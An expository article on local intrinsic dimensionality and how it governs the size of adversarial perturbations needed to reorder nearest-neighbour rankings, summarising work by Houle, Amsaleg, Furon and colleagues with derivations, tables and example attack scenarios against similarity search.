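# Local intrinsic dimensionality and the adversarial vulnerability of classifiers

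## Nearest neighbours, adversarial perturbations and local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of nearby data points grows as one moves outward from a given point in a data set. Michael Houle, then at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, proposed it in 2013 for the study of similarity search, the task of finding the stored items most like a given one. Since 2016 Houle, Laurent Amsaleg and several co-authors have argued that where LID is high, an attacker can mislead a similarity-based system with a smaller change.

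### Small changes and near neighbours

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change a system's output. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-classifying neural network, had recognised correctly. They shifted each pixel value up or down by 0.007, whichever raised the network's error. That is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, converted to the scale GoogLeNet uses. The network then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019), though a person sees the same panda.

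An adversarial perturbation works mainly because of its direction. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise of the same size often has essentially no effect, because its contributions cancel on average. Current systems are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

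The size of a perturbation can be measured in more than one way. Goodfellow and colleagues capped the change to any single pixel. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses the Euclidean distance between the original input and the altered one, as does most nearest-neighbour theory.

That theory concerns a much simpler system than a deep network. A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier stores a collection of labelled examples. It ranks them by their distance from a new input, called the query, and takes a majority vote among the k closest. With k = 1, it copies the label of the nearest example. Nearest-neighbour retrieval ranks items in the same way but doesn't use labels, and returns the k closest items.

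*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2022) lists security applications of nearest-neighbour search. Social networks compare uploads with a library of forbidden or copyrighted material, and fraud detectors look for transactions that resemble no others. An attacker can defeat these systems by changing the order of the neighbours. If a platform inspects only the 100 closest matches to an upload, a pirated clip goes undetected once its original falls to rank 101. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* also lists k-NN classifiers among the models vulnerable to attack, along with logistic regression and decision trees.

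A nearest-neighbour system depends entirely on the distances from the query. How far an attacker must move a point to reorder those distances therefore depends on how tightly they bunch together, which LID measures.

### Reading dimension off growth

Doubling the length of a line segment doubles its size. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a solid ball multiplies its volume by eight. In m dimensions the volume of a ball grows as r^m, so two radii and the two corresponding volumes are enough to recover m:

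V₂/V₁ = (r₂/r₁)^m, and hence m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, presents the growth of a ball's volume with its radius as a way to find an unknown dimension. We already know the dimension of ordinary space, but the method becomes useful when we replace volume with the number of data points inside the ball, as David Karger and Matthias Ruhl did in 2002 to analyse how much computation a search takes. If 50 points lie within distance 1 of the query and 400 lie within distance 2, doubling the radius multiplies the count by 8, or 2³. The data around the query therefore grow as they would in three dimensions, however many coordinates each point has.

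Counts change in jumps as the radius grows, so Houle's definition uses a probability. Each query has its own function F, where F(r) is the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the query. In a dataset of n points, about n·F(r) should fall inside the ball of radius r around the query.

Chelly, Houle and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, illustrate the idea with three sets of points in the plane, built so that F(r) equals r, r² and r⁴. They draw a disc holding about 120 points around each set's reference point, then enlarge its radius by a factor of 1.4. The larger disc should hold about 168 points in the first set, 235 in the second and 461 in the third. The three discs start with the same number of points but differ in their relative gain.

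The definition follows from making the enlargement very small. Take the radii r and (1+ε)r, put F in place of volume, and let ε shrink to zero:

[ln F((1+ε)r) − ln F(r)] / ln(1+ε) → r·F′(r)/F(r).

Here F′(r) is the derivative of F, the probability density of the distances. The right-hand side is about the percentage by which the number of points inside the radius grows when the radius grows by one per cent, at least while the value is small. At a value of 3, a one per cent larger radius takes in 3 per cent more points. At 30 it takes in about 35 per cent more, because the growth compounds. Houle calls this property indiscriminability, and proves that it and intrinsic dimensionality have the same formula. Where the value is high, distance is a poor way to distinguish near points from slightly less near ones.

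LID proper is the limit of that ratio at the query itself:

ℓ = lim r·F′(r)/F(r) as r → 0.

It is often handier to define ℓ by the condition that, for any fixed factor λ > 0, the ratio F(λr)/F(r) tends to λ^ℓ as r goes to 0. This follows from the first limit because ln F(λr) − ln F(r) is the integral of F′(t)/F(t) from r to λr. Close to the query, F′(t)/F(t) is nearly ℓ/t, so the integral tends to ℓ·ln λ, and taking exponentials gives λ^ℓ. Furon starts from the ratio form, which is slightly more general, but the two forms give the same ℓ wherever the first limit exists.

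### A flat sheet, and data that are less tidy

Suppose the data lie uniformly on a flat m-dimensional sheet of total volume A, inside a space with many more coordinates, and that the query is on the sheet and away from its edge. A ball of radius r around the query cuts the sheet in an m-dimensional ball. The volume of that piece is c·r^m, where c depends only on m (for m = 2 it is π). So

F(r) = c·r^m/A,  F′(r) = m·c·r^(m−1)/A,  and r·F′(r)/F(r) = m.

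The constants cancel, and ℓ does not depend on the number of coordinates in the surrounding space. For example, dust on a sheet of paper has ℓ = 2 whether we record its position with three coordinates or two thousand.

A data manifold is a lower-dimensional surface on or near which data lie. It may be curved, since a small enough patch of a smooth surface is almost flat, and the density may vary smoothly as long as it does not vanish at the query. Furon gives the example of a Gaussian cloud spread over a flat subspace of dimension d′ that passes through the query, where ℓ = d′. The query must lie on the surface. If it is at a height g above the surface, no data lie within g of it, so the ratio r·F′(r)/F(r) has no limit at zero and is very large at radii just above g. Attacked inputs may lie off the manifold in this way.

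ℓ need not be a whole number. If the density of points in a plane varies with distance r from the query as r^a, the probability of landing within r grows as r^(2+a), so ℓ = 2 + a, and a = 0.5 gives ℓ = 2.5. The sets that Chelly and colleagues drew fit the same formula. In the one with ℓ = 4, the points thin out towards the reference point (a = 2), and in the one with ℓ = 1, they crowd around it (a = −1). LID can exceed the number of coordinates, as it does in the first set, because it depends only on the distribution of distances. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) treats ℓ for real data as a rough indication of the dimension of the surface that would best fit the data near the query.

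The value of ℓ also depends on the distance measure, so it means little unless that measure is stated. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres does not change ℓ. But by a rule in Houle's 2015 report, squaring every distance halves it, even though the neighbours stay in the same order.

LID differs from density in that it measures how quickly the number of points within a radius changes with the radius, rather than how many points there are. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two points that score the same on three common density measures. Each has 50 neighbours, an average neighbour distance of 0.19 and a kernel density (a smoothed local count) of 0.92, yet the estimated LID is about 1.53 at one and 4.36 at the other. Under an exact power law, the average neighbour distance is a fraction ℓ/(ℓ+1) of the neighbourhood's radius, where ℓ is the LID. This fraction is 60 per cent for the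 first value and 81 per cent for the second. When LID is high, most neighbours therefore lie near the neighbourhood's edge, at nearly equal distances from the query.

### Estimating LID from a list of distances

F is unknown in practice, and one has only the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k from the query to its k nearest neighbours. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, derive an estimate by maximum likelihood, that is, by picking the ℓ under which the observed distances are most probable. Near the query, a distance x within a neighbourhood of radius w has probability density ℓ·x^(ℓ−1)/w^ℓ. Multiply these densities over all the observed distances, take the logarithm, and set its derivative with respect to ℓ to zero. With r_k as the radius w, the result is

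ℓ̂ = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(r_i/r_k) ]⁻¹.

Statisticians already knew this formula as the Hill estimator, which they use for the exponent of a power-law tail.

Suppose a point's five nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0. Dividing each distance by the largest gives 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The natural logarithms of these ratios are −0.693, −0.357, −0.223, −0.105 and 0, which sum to −1.378. Their average is −0.276, so the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 1/0.276, or about 3.6. If the four nearer neighbours were all at distance 1.9, the estimate would be about 24.

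Five distances are far too few for a reliable estimate. The last logarithm is always zero, so it would also be reasonable to divide the sum by four instead of five, which alone lowers the estimate to 2.9. For large samples, Amsaleg and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as about ℓ²/k, along with a formula for a confidence interval. For the five distances, the formula gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 29, although the sample is really too small for it. The same estimate from 100 neighbours would have an interval of roughly 3.0 to 4.5.

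Using more neighbours has a drawback, however, because the definition is a limit at distance zero and each extra neighbour widens the region over which the power law has to hold. Furon uses 100 neighbours in datasets of a billion vectors, where even the hundredth is likely to be close, and 1,000 in two smaller image collections.

### Three things called dimension

The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates in a data point. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 coordinates. The intrinsic dimension is the number of degrees of freedom in the data. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the minimum number of latent variables needed to represent the data. Photographs of one rigid object on a turntable, under a lamp of adjustable brightness, have two degrees of freedom at any resolution: the object's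 rotation and the lamp's brightness. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) gives a value for each point instead of one for the whole dataset.

The distinction matters because people blame high dimension for many failures in data analysis without saying which kind they mean. In *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024) argue that most of these difficulties do not depend directly on the number of attributes, and that intrinsic dimension explains them better. Furon judges the relation between ℓ and the ambient dimension to be weak. Furon represents each image in ImageNet and CIFAR by 2,048 network features. These two collections often give values of ℓ above 30, which is high for LID but a small fraction of 2,048. Three other collections, one of image features and two from web search, have 96 or 100 coordinates and often give values below 5.

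A single estimate of dimensionality for a whole dataset is also a poor guide to how exposed a particular query is, because local dimensionality can vary across the data. If half the data lie along a thread and half on a sheet, ℓ is 1 at points on the thread and 2 at points on the sheet, and no single value is right for both. Amsaleg and colleagues profiled several real datasets in their 2015 paper and concluded that one global figure is generally not enough. Houle proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, the Hausdorff dimension, a classical global measure, lies between the lowest and highest local values. Chelly and colleagues note that in practice global estimates tend to be higher than local ones, since a whole dataset usually takes more degrees of freedom to describe than its parts do.

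### The proposed link to vulnerability

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016) first connected LID with adversarial attack in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a technical report that Japan's National Institute of Informatics published that June. They claimed that 1-NN classifiers become easier to subvert as LID rises, because the expected amount of noise needed to make a query's k-th nearest neighbour its nearest shrinks. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017) followed with a workshop paper of the same title at an IEEE meeting on information forensics in Rennes that December.

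The journal version, *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2021), focuses instead on retrieval, where the output is a list of neighbours, and analyses how large a perturbation of the query is needed to change a ranking. It covers moves towards and away from a target point, and for each it considers both the target's rank among the query's neighbours and the query's rank among the target's neighbours. This result is more limited than the 2016 title suggests, because a neighbour's rank can change without any label changing.

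## How large a perturbation changes a neighbour's rank

The simplest attack on a ranking moves one stored point and leaves the query and everything else in place. Suppose the point is the query's k_x-th nearest neighbour, at distance x, and the attacker wants it to be the k_t-th nearest, where k_t is a smaller number. The current k_t-th neighbour is at distance t, so the moved point must end up within t of the query. The shortest route runs straight towards the query and has length x − t. By the triangle inequality, no other route can be shorter. The relative perturbation, which is the length of the move divided by the original distance, is therefore at least

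δ = (x − t)/x = 1 − t/x.

Furon describes the attack this way and notes that Sabour and colleagues used the same ratio in their 2016 work on manipulating the internal representations of neural networks. An attacker who must halve the distance needs δ = 0.5. The difficulty of the attack depends only on the ratio between two neighbour distances, and LID determines the typical value of that ratio.

### From ranks to distances

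Close to the query, the probability F(r) is about c·r^ℓ, where c is a constant, so about n·c·r^ℓ of the n data points should lie within distance r. Setting this number equal to a rank k and solving for r gives the typical distance of the k-th neighbour:

r_k = (k/(n·c))^(1/ℓ).

Distance therefore grows as the rank to the power 1/ℓ. With ℓ = 2, the 100th neighbour is typically 10 times as far away as the first. With ℓ = 30, it is only 1.17 times as far away. Dividing the distance at rank k_t by the distance at rank k_x cancels both n and c:

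t/x ≈ (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ), and hence δ ≈ 1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ).

This is the central formula of the 2021 paper by Amsaleg and colleagues. In the earlier example, 50 points lay within distance 1 of the query and 400 within distance 2, so ℓ = 3. Moving the 400th neighbour to rank 50 halves its distance, from 2 to 1, and the formula agrees, giving δ = 1 − (1/8)^(1/3) = 0.5. If ℓ were 30, the same change of rank would require a δ of only 0.067.

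The table gives δ for two changes of rank. It also gives a simpler estimate for the first of them, ln(100)/ℓ.

| LID (ℓ) | δ, rank 100 to rank 1 | Estimate ln(100)/ℓ | δ, rank 100 to rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.023 |

At ℓ = 5, the attacker has to remove 60 per cent of the distance between the query and its 100th neighbour to make that neighbour the nearest. At ℓ = 100, removing 4.5 per cent is enough.

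The estimate comes from writing (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ) as e^(−u), with u = ln(k_x/k_t)/ℓ, and replacing 1 − e^(−u) with u, which is close when u is small. The estimate is always too high, by half at ℓ = 5. From ℓ = 30 upwards it is accurate enough for most purposes, and doubling the LID roughly halves the perturbation.

The ranks matter much less than the LID because they affect δ only through a logarithm, as Furon points out. At ℓ = 30, an attacker can bring a point from rank 1,000,000 to rank 1 with a δ of 0.37, the same δ needed to bring a point from rank 100 to rank 1 at ℓ = 10. A point far down the ranking is therefore not much safer than one near the top, provided the power law still holds at its distance.

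### Relative and absolute size

The formula gives the perturbation δ as a fraction of the point's distance from the query, and that distance also depends on the LID. Suppose a million points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly and the query is at the centre, so that F(r) = r^ℓ exactly. The typical gap between the 100th neighbour and the first is 0.095 at ℓ = 5, 0.147 at ℓ = 10, 0.105 at ℓ = 30 and 0.041 at ℓ = 100. Between ℓ = 5 and ℓ = 10, δ falls from 0.60 to 0.37, but the attacker has to move the point further because the neighbours are further from the query.

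The link between high LID and easy attack therefore applies to relative perturbations. It does not always hold when the attacker has a fixed absolute budget, such as a limit on the Euclidean length of the change.

Adding data also reduces the absolute perturbation required. The formula for δ does not include the number of points n, but the distances shrink as n^(−1/ℓ). If a collection grows from a million items to a billion, the typical distance to a neighbour of given rank falls by about three quarters at ℓ = 5 and by about a fifth at ℓ = 30. Furon notes that the absolute perturbation goes to zero in the limit of infinite data, whatever the LID, which is why the theorems concern the relative perturbation.

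### The theorems and their assumptions

In the 2016 report and the 2017 paper, Amsaleg and colleagues covered only the case k_t = 1, and stated the result "in expectation". Their 2021 paper covers other target ranks too, and makes a stronger claim. By Furon's account, its Theorem 2 concerns a growing dataset and any sufficiently small number ε > 0. If the relative perturbation exceeds

1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ) + ε,

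then the attacker is sure to bring the point to a rank below k_t.

The theorem needs only two assumptions about the data. First, the distances from the query to the data points are independent draws from a single distribution F. Second, F(λr)/F(r) tends to λ^ℓ as r tends to zero, which is the ratio form of the definition of LID. Neither assumption involves labels, the number of coordinates or the directions in which the points lie.

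The second assumption is slightly weaker than F(r) ≈ c·r^ℓ. For example, r^ℓ·ln(1/r) satisfies it, even though no constant c fits that function near zero. Furon justifies the assumption with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. The distances to the nearest few neighbours are the smallest values in a large sample and cannot be negative, so the theory leads one to expect a power law.

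The ranks k_x and k_t stay fixed as n grows, so the k_x-th neighbour gets closer to the query, where the power law is accurate. If k_x were instead a fixed share of the dataset, say a tenth, the neighbour's distance would settle at some positive value, where the power law for F near zero need not hold.

For expected ranks, the result follows in three steps:

1. Let x be the distance at which the expected number of points is k_x, so that n·F(x) = k_x.
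2. Move the point to distance (1 − δ)x. The expected number of points within this new distance is n·F((1 − δ)x), which equals k_x·F((1 − δ)x)/F(x).
3. As n grows, x shrinks to zero and the ratio of the two values of F tends to (1 − δ)^ℓ. The expected number therefore tends to k_x·(1 − δ)^ℓ, which is below k_t exactly when δ is greater than 1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ).

The margin ε allows for the difference between a finite dataset and the limit. For any fixed ε, a large enough dataset makes the error in the ratio small enough for the margin to cover. For a move from rank 100 to rank 1 at ℓ = 30, adding ε = 0.01 to the perturbation lowers the limiting expected number from 1 to about 0.70.

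How large the error is at a finite distance depends on how steady the growth of F is. Furon, in *SAIDA*, a set of slides on the security of AI for defence, reproduces several pages from a draft of the 2021 paper. They include a theorem that Houle proved in 2015. Write ID(s) for the ratio s·F′(s)/F(s), whose limit at zero is ℓ. For two distances r < w, Houle's theorem gives

F(r)/F(w) = (r/w)^ℓ · exp( ∫ (ℓ − ID(s))/s ds ),

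where the integral runs from r to w. The first factor is the power law and the second is a correction. If ID(s) equals ℓ all the way from r to w, the integral is zero and the power law is exact. Suppose instead that ℓ = 30 and that ID(s) differs from 30 by at most 1 between the typical distances of the first and 100th neighbours. The correction then lies between 0.86 and 1.17. An error of 17 per cent in the ratio of ranks changes δ by only about 0.005, because the formula takes the 30th root of that ratio.

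The captions in the draft refer to a "distributional rank", labelled F, which suggests that the theorem's ranks are computed from the distribution of distances, like the expected number n·F(r), rather than counted in a particular dataset. The three steps above are enough for expected ranks. In an actual dataset, however, there is still a fair chance that some other point is closer when the expected number is one, and Furon, a co-author of the 2021 paper, later showed that the attack succeeds only with a certain probability.

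### Four ways to move the query

In all four cases of the 2021 paper, the query moves and the dataset stays fixed. Amsaleg and colleagues call a case query-centric if it concerns the target's rank among the query's neighbours, and target-centric if it concerns the query's rank among the target's neighbours.

Two points' ranks on each other's neighbour lists can be very different. If an isolated point's nearest neighbour belongs to a tight cluster with a hundred other points, the isolated point is only about 100th on that neighbour's list.

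Each of the four combinations has practical uses:

- **Closer, query-centric.** A user may want a search engine's results for a picture without revealing the picture. Furon cites an attack by Tolias, Radenović and Chum (2019), who altered an unrelated image, such as one of a flower, until it retrieved the same results as the picture they wanted to hide.
- **Farther, query-centric.** The pirate who pushes a clip's original down to rank 101 attacks in this way. Furon describes an early attack of this kind from 2012, in which Do and colleagues stopped an image search from returning a given picture by exploiting the way it recorded the orientation of local details.
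- **Closer, target-centric.** A seller edits a product listing so that it appears among the "similar items" on a best-seller's page. The listing plays the part of the query and the best-seller is the target.
- **Farther, target-centric.** A bank reviews the 100 accounts that most resemble a known fraudulent one. The holder of another account changes its pattern of payments until it ranks 101st.

The target-centric cases need almost no new mathematics, because the query moves relative to a fixed target just as the stored point moved relative to a fixed query at the start of this section. The formula for moving closer is the same, except that F now describes distances from the target and ℓ is the LID at the target.

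For moving away, the target rank k_t is larger than the present rank k_x, so t is larger than x. The distance has to grow from x to t, which gives

δ = t/x − 1 ≈ (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ) − 1.

Moving from rank 1 to rank 100 requires a δ of 1.51 at ℓ = 5, 0.58 at ℓ = 10, 0.17 at ℓ = 30 and 0.047 at ℓ = 100. These values are higher than those for moving from rank 100 to rank 1 because the same gap in distance is a larger fraction of the shorter starting distance. The difference in δ between the two directions is large when ℓ is small and almost disappears when ℓ is large.

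If the pirate's clip has ℓ = 30 and the original is its nearest neighbour at a typical distance, the clip has to move about 17 per cent of that distance to push the original to rank 101. A nearly exact copy starts much closer to the original than a typical nearest neighbour, so it has to move many times its starting distance to have the same effect.

### Why the formula survives when the list moves too

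The query-centric cases are harder because moving the query changes its distance to every other point. A flat sheet of evenly spread data shows why the formula still holds. Suppose the query moves a distance δx straight towards a target at distance x. The target is now (1 − δ)x away, and the points that rank ahead of it are those inside a ball of that radius around the query's new position. This ball lies inside the old ball of radius x and touches its surface only at the target, so the move puts no new points ahead of the target and removes many old ones. On a sheet of dimension ℓ, the new ball has (1 − δ)^ℓ times the old one's volume, so the expected number of points inside falls from k_x to k_x·(1 − δ)^ℓ. Setting this equal to k_t gives the same formula as before.

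When the query moves directly away from the target, the new ball has radius (1 + δ)x and contains the old one. Every point that was ahead of the target therefore stays ahead, and new ones move ahead of it. The expected number of points in the ball rises to k_x·(1 + δ)^ℓ, which again gives the formula for moving away.

Real data are not perfectly even, and distances from the query's new position have their own distribution. Furon, Amsaleg and colleagues argue that the query and a target of fixed rank draw together as the dataset grows, and so come to share an LID. This requires ℓ to vary smoothly, which is reasonable on a single smooth surface but can fail in a finite dataset where a thread of data meets a sheet. A query on the thread may have a target on the sheet, and no single value of ℓ then describes both.

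The density of the data also has to be similar at the two positions, but differences affect δ fairly little. If c is twice as large at the new position, twice as many rivals lie within any given distance, and the attacker has to overcome a rank ratio of 200 instead of 100. This raises δ from 0.142 to 0.162 at ℓ = 30, and from 0.60 to 0.65 at ℓ = 5.

### Overtaking a single rival

Moving the query has one small advantage over moving the stored point, which shows up when only one rival stands in the way. Put the query at the origin and the target at distance x along one axis. Put the rival at distance t, less than x, in a perpendicular direction. After the query has moved a distance s towards the target, the target is x − s away. By Pythagoras's theorem, the rival's distance is now √(t² + s²). The two are equal when

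(x − s)² = t² + s², which gives s = (x² − t²)/(2x).

This equals (x − t) times (x + t)/(2x), and the second factor is less than 1 because t is less than x. The query therefore moves less than x − t, the distance the target would have to move if the query stayed still. The query can move less because its movement also takes it farther from the rival.

If x and t are the typical distances of the 100th and first neighbours, the query has to travel 0.132x instead of 0.142x at ℓ = 30, and 0.044x instead of 0.045x at ℓ = 100. The reduction is much larger at ℓ = 5, from 0.60x to 0.42x, but a perpendicular rival is less typical there. On a flat sheet of dimension ℓ, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√ℓ. This is 0.18 for ℓ = 30 and 0.10 for ℓ = 100, both close to the value of 0 for a right angle, but 0.45 for ℓ = 5.

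For a rival at an angle θ from the direction of the target, the same calculation gives

s = (x² − t²) / (2(x − t·cos θ)).

If the rival lies directly on the opposite side of the query from the target, the query needs to move only (x − t)/2, because each step towards the target is also an equal step away from the rival. If the rival lies directly between the query and the target, the query has to move (x + t)/2, past the rival to the midpoint between the rival and the target.

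An attacker who wants to make the 100th neighbour the nearest must bring it closer than the other 99, some of which lie partly in the target's direction. A neighbour at distance 0.9x becomes farther away than the target after a move of 0.095x if it is at right angles to the target, but only after 0.17x if the angle is 60 degrees. The nearest of the 99 is therefore not always the last to become farther away than the target. Counting the points left in the smaller ball accounts for every angle, and for evenly spread data it again gives a typical perturbation of 1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ).

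## The exact distribution of that perturbation, and how it fits real data

The formula δ ≈ 1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ) puts every neighbour at the typical distance for its rank. Actual distances scatter around those values, so two queries with the same LID can need quite different perturbations. Furon worked out how much they differ in an alternative proof of the result, which first appeared in 2020 and which Furon revised in 2022. For a large dataset, the smallest relative perturbation that brings a point from rank k_x to rank k_t is a random quantity:

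Δ = 1 − B^(1/ℓ), where B follows a Beta(k_t, k_x − k_t) distribution.

Beta distributions describe random numbers between 0 and 1, and their two parameters set where the numbers tend to fall. The mean of B is k_t/k_x, and replacing B with this mean gives the earlier formula. Furon's appendix misprints the mean as (k_x − k_t)/k_x, but the final formula for the expected perturbation uses the correct value.

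### Order statistics and the Beta distribution

Order statistics are the values of a random sample sorted from smallest to largest. The distance to the k-th neighbour is the k-th order statistic of the n distances from the query. If we draw m random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, the j-th smallest follows a Beta(j, m + 1 − j) distribution. For example, the smallest of 99 such numbers follows Beta(1, 99) and averages 1/100.

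Furon's limit then follows in four steps:

1. Let x be the distance of the k_x-th neighbour. Exactly k_x − 1 points are closer to the query, and once we know x, their distances are independent draws from the part of F below x.
2. For each of these points, at distance r, calculate the ratio F(r)/F(x). Since F(r) is the probability of landing within r, the ratios fall evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of F.
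3. The k_t-th smallest of these k_x − 1 ratios is F(t)/F(x), where t is the distance of the k_t-th neighbour. It therefore follows Beta(k_t, k_x − k_t), and this is exact for a dataset of any size.
4. As the dataset grows, x shrinks to zero and F(t)/F(x) approaches (t/x)^ℓ, by the ratio form of the definition of LID. So t/x approaches B^(1/ℓ), and δ = 1 − t/x approaches 1 − B^(1/ℓ).

Furon's own proof is longer, but it also gives the exact chance of success for any finite n. It integrates over the joint density of t and x, then finds the limit with Laplace's method, which approximates an integral by the region that contributes most to it. In the exact expression, the shape of F matters only through the ratio F((1 − δ)x)/F(x), averaged over the possible values of x. In the limit, this ratio becomes (1 − δ)^ℓ.

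We can also find the chance of success by counting rivals. An attacker who spends δ moves the point to distance (1 − δ)x, and succeeds if fewer than k_t of the k_x − 1 nearer neighbours are closer than that. Each of them is closer with probability (1 − δ)^ℓ, independently of the others. To reach rank 1, the attacker needs all of them to be farther away, so

P(success) = (1 − (1 − δ)^ℓ)^(k_x − 1).

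The same count applies when an attacker moves the query straight towards the target through evenly spread data, because each neighbour that started nearer to the query than the target again has probability (1 − δ)^ℓ of remaining nearer.

### A probability in place of a guarantee

Suppose an attacker wants to bring the 100th neighbour to rank 1 where ℓ = 10. The basic formula gives δ = 0.37. Each of the 99 nearer neighbours then has a 1 in 100 chance of staying ahead, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.99^99, or about 37 per cent. The two figures match by coincidence, since δ varies with LID but the chance of success does not. The formula always sets (1 − δ)^ℓ to 1/100 for this change of rank, which gives a 37 per cent chance at every LID.

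Adding 0.05 to the perturbation raises the chance of success to about 65 per cent. The median perturbation required is about 0.39 and the mean about 0.40. An attacker needs 0.53 for a 95 per cent chance of success and 0.60 for a 99 per cent chance.

Furon says that this contradicts the 2021 theorem, according to which success is certain for any margin ε above the formula, however small, once the dataset is large enough. The 65 per cent above is the limit for an infinitely large dataset. More data brings the distances closer to a power law, but the ratio of the nearest neighbour's distance to the 100th neighbour's stays just as random, because the ranks do not change.

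The disagreement disappears if the theorem concerns expected ranks. With the extra 0.05, the expected number of neighbours still ahead of the moved point is about 0.43, which is below one, so the attack succeeds by the expected-rank standard. But the actual number is zero about 65 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, at least one neighbour is still ahead and the attack fails.

The wording of both the draft in Furon's slides and the 2017 paper by Amsaleg and colleagues supports this reading. But the draft also calls its curve a sufficiency bound and plots it over a map of the probability of success, and Furon, a co-author, took the theorem to be about actual ranks. If the theorem is about expected ranks, it is correct, but it doesn't guarantee the attacker a place in an actual list of results.

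How much this matters depends on the LID. Adding 0.05 to the formula gives a success rate of 60 per cent at ℓ = 5, 85 per cent at ℓ = 30 and 99.5 per cent at ℓ = 100. At high LID, a small margin therefore brings the success rate close to the certainty stated in the theorem.

These probabilities apply to someone who knows the ranks and the LID but not the distances. The randomness comes from where the data points lie, so an attacker who can look up the distances can calculate 1 − t/x directly.

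### How widely the requirement varies

The table gives the distribution for a move from rank 100 to rank 1. An attacker succeeds one time in ten with a perturbation of the size in the 10 per cent column, and nine times in ten with one of the size in the 90 per cent column.

| LID (ℓ) | Basic formula | 10% succeed | Median | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
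| 30 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.048 | 0.066 |

The median is a little above the basic formula's value in every row. For a target rank of 1, the median is exactly 1 − (1 − 2^(−1/(k_x − 1)))^(1/ℓ). For target ranks of 2 or more, Furon gives the approximation 1 − ((k_t − 1/3)/(k_x − 2/3))^(1/ℓ), which is very close to the basic formula unless k_t is small.

Furon concludes that the required perturbation falls and concentrates around its expected value as ℓ grows. In absolute terms, the spread does narrow, with the gap between the table's 10 and 90 per cent columns shrinking from about 0.22 at ℓ = 5 to 0.03 at ℓ = 100. But the spread doesn't shrink as a proportion of the required perturbation. The 90 per cent figure is 1.4 times the 10 per cent figure at ℓ = 5 and 1.8 times at ℓ = 100. When ℓ is large, Δ is close to −ln(B)/ℓ, so a higher LID scales the whole distribution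 down without reducing its relative spread. A defender who knows that ℓ = 100 can be confident that the required perturbation is small, but can't predict its size to within a smaller percentage than at ℓ = 30.

The required perturbation is more predictable when the target rank k_t is larger. B varies less in that case because the tenth neighbour's distance depends on ten points and the first neighbour's on only one. For a move from rank 100 to rank 10 at ℓ = 30, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the required perturbation are about 0.063 and 0.088, a ratio of 1.4. For this move, a perturbation of exactly the size the basic formula gives succeeds about 46 per cent of the time.

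For a point moving away from the query, Furon derives a companion result, Δ = B^(−1/ℓ) − 1, where B follows Beta(k_x, k_t − k_x). At ℓ = 10, the median perturbation needed to push the nearest neighbour out to rank 100 is 0.64 times its original distance, compared with 0.58 from the basic formula. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.46 and 0.98. The 90th percentile is so high because a nearest neighbour sometimes starts unusually close to the query, which makes any given move a larger multiple of its starting distance.

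### Tests by Amsaleg and colleagues

Amsaleg and colleagues tested the link between LID and perturbation on synthetic and real data in the 2016 report and again in the 2017 paper. They say the experiments in the 2021 paper support the claim that rankings become easier to subvert as intrinsic dimensionality rises.

The draft pages in Furon's slides include some of these experiments. The synthetic tests used a million points and k = 1,000. The plots show how the share of successful attacks varies with LID and perturbation size, along with the theoretical bound. They cover all four combinations of closer or farther and query-centric or target-centric. The LID scale runs to 1,000, far above the usual values in real data. For a move from rank 1,000 to rank 1, the basic formula gives a δ of 0.21 at ℓ = 30, 0.034 at ℓ = 200 and 0.007 at ℓ = 1,000.

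The real data came from BIGANN, with a billion descriptions of small image patches; ImageNet, with 1.3 million images; and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images. The team measured the minimum distance a query had to move for its k-th neighbour to become its nearest, with k = 100 for BIGANN and 1,000 for the other two. They plotted the mean and standard deviation of this minimum perturbation against the estimated LID, alongside the theoretical curve.

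An average like this is a weak test of whether the theorem gives a guarantee or only a probability, because it would be much the same either way. For a move from rank 1,000 to rank 1 at ℓ = 30, Furon's distribution has a mean of 0.22, and the basic formula gives 0.21. The standard deviation is more informative, because Furon's distribution predicts one of about 0.03, whereas under a guarantee hardly any query would need more than the formula's amount.

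### Furon's six collections

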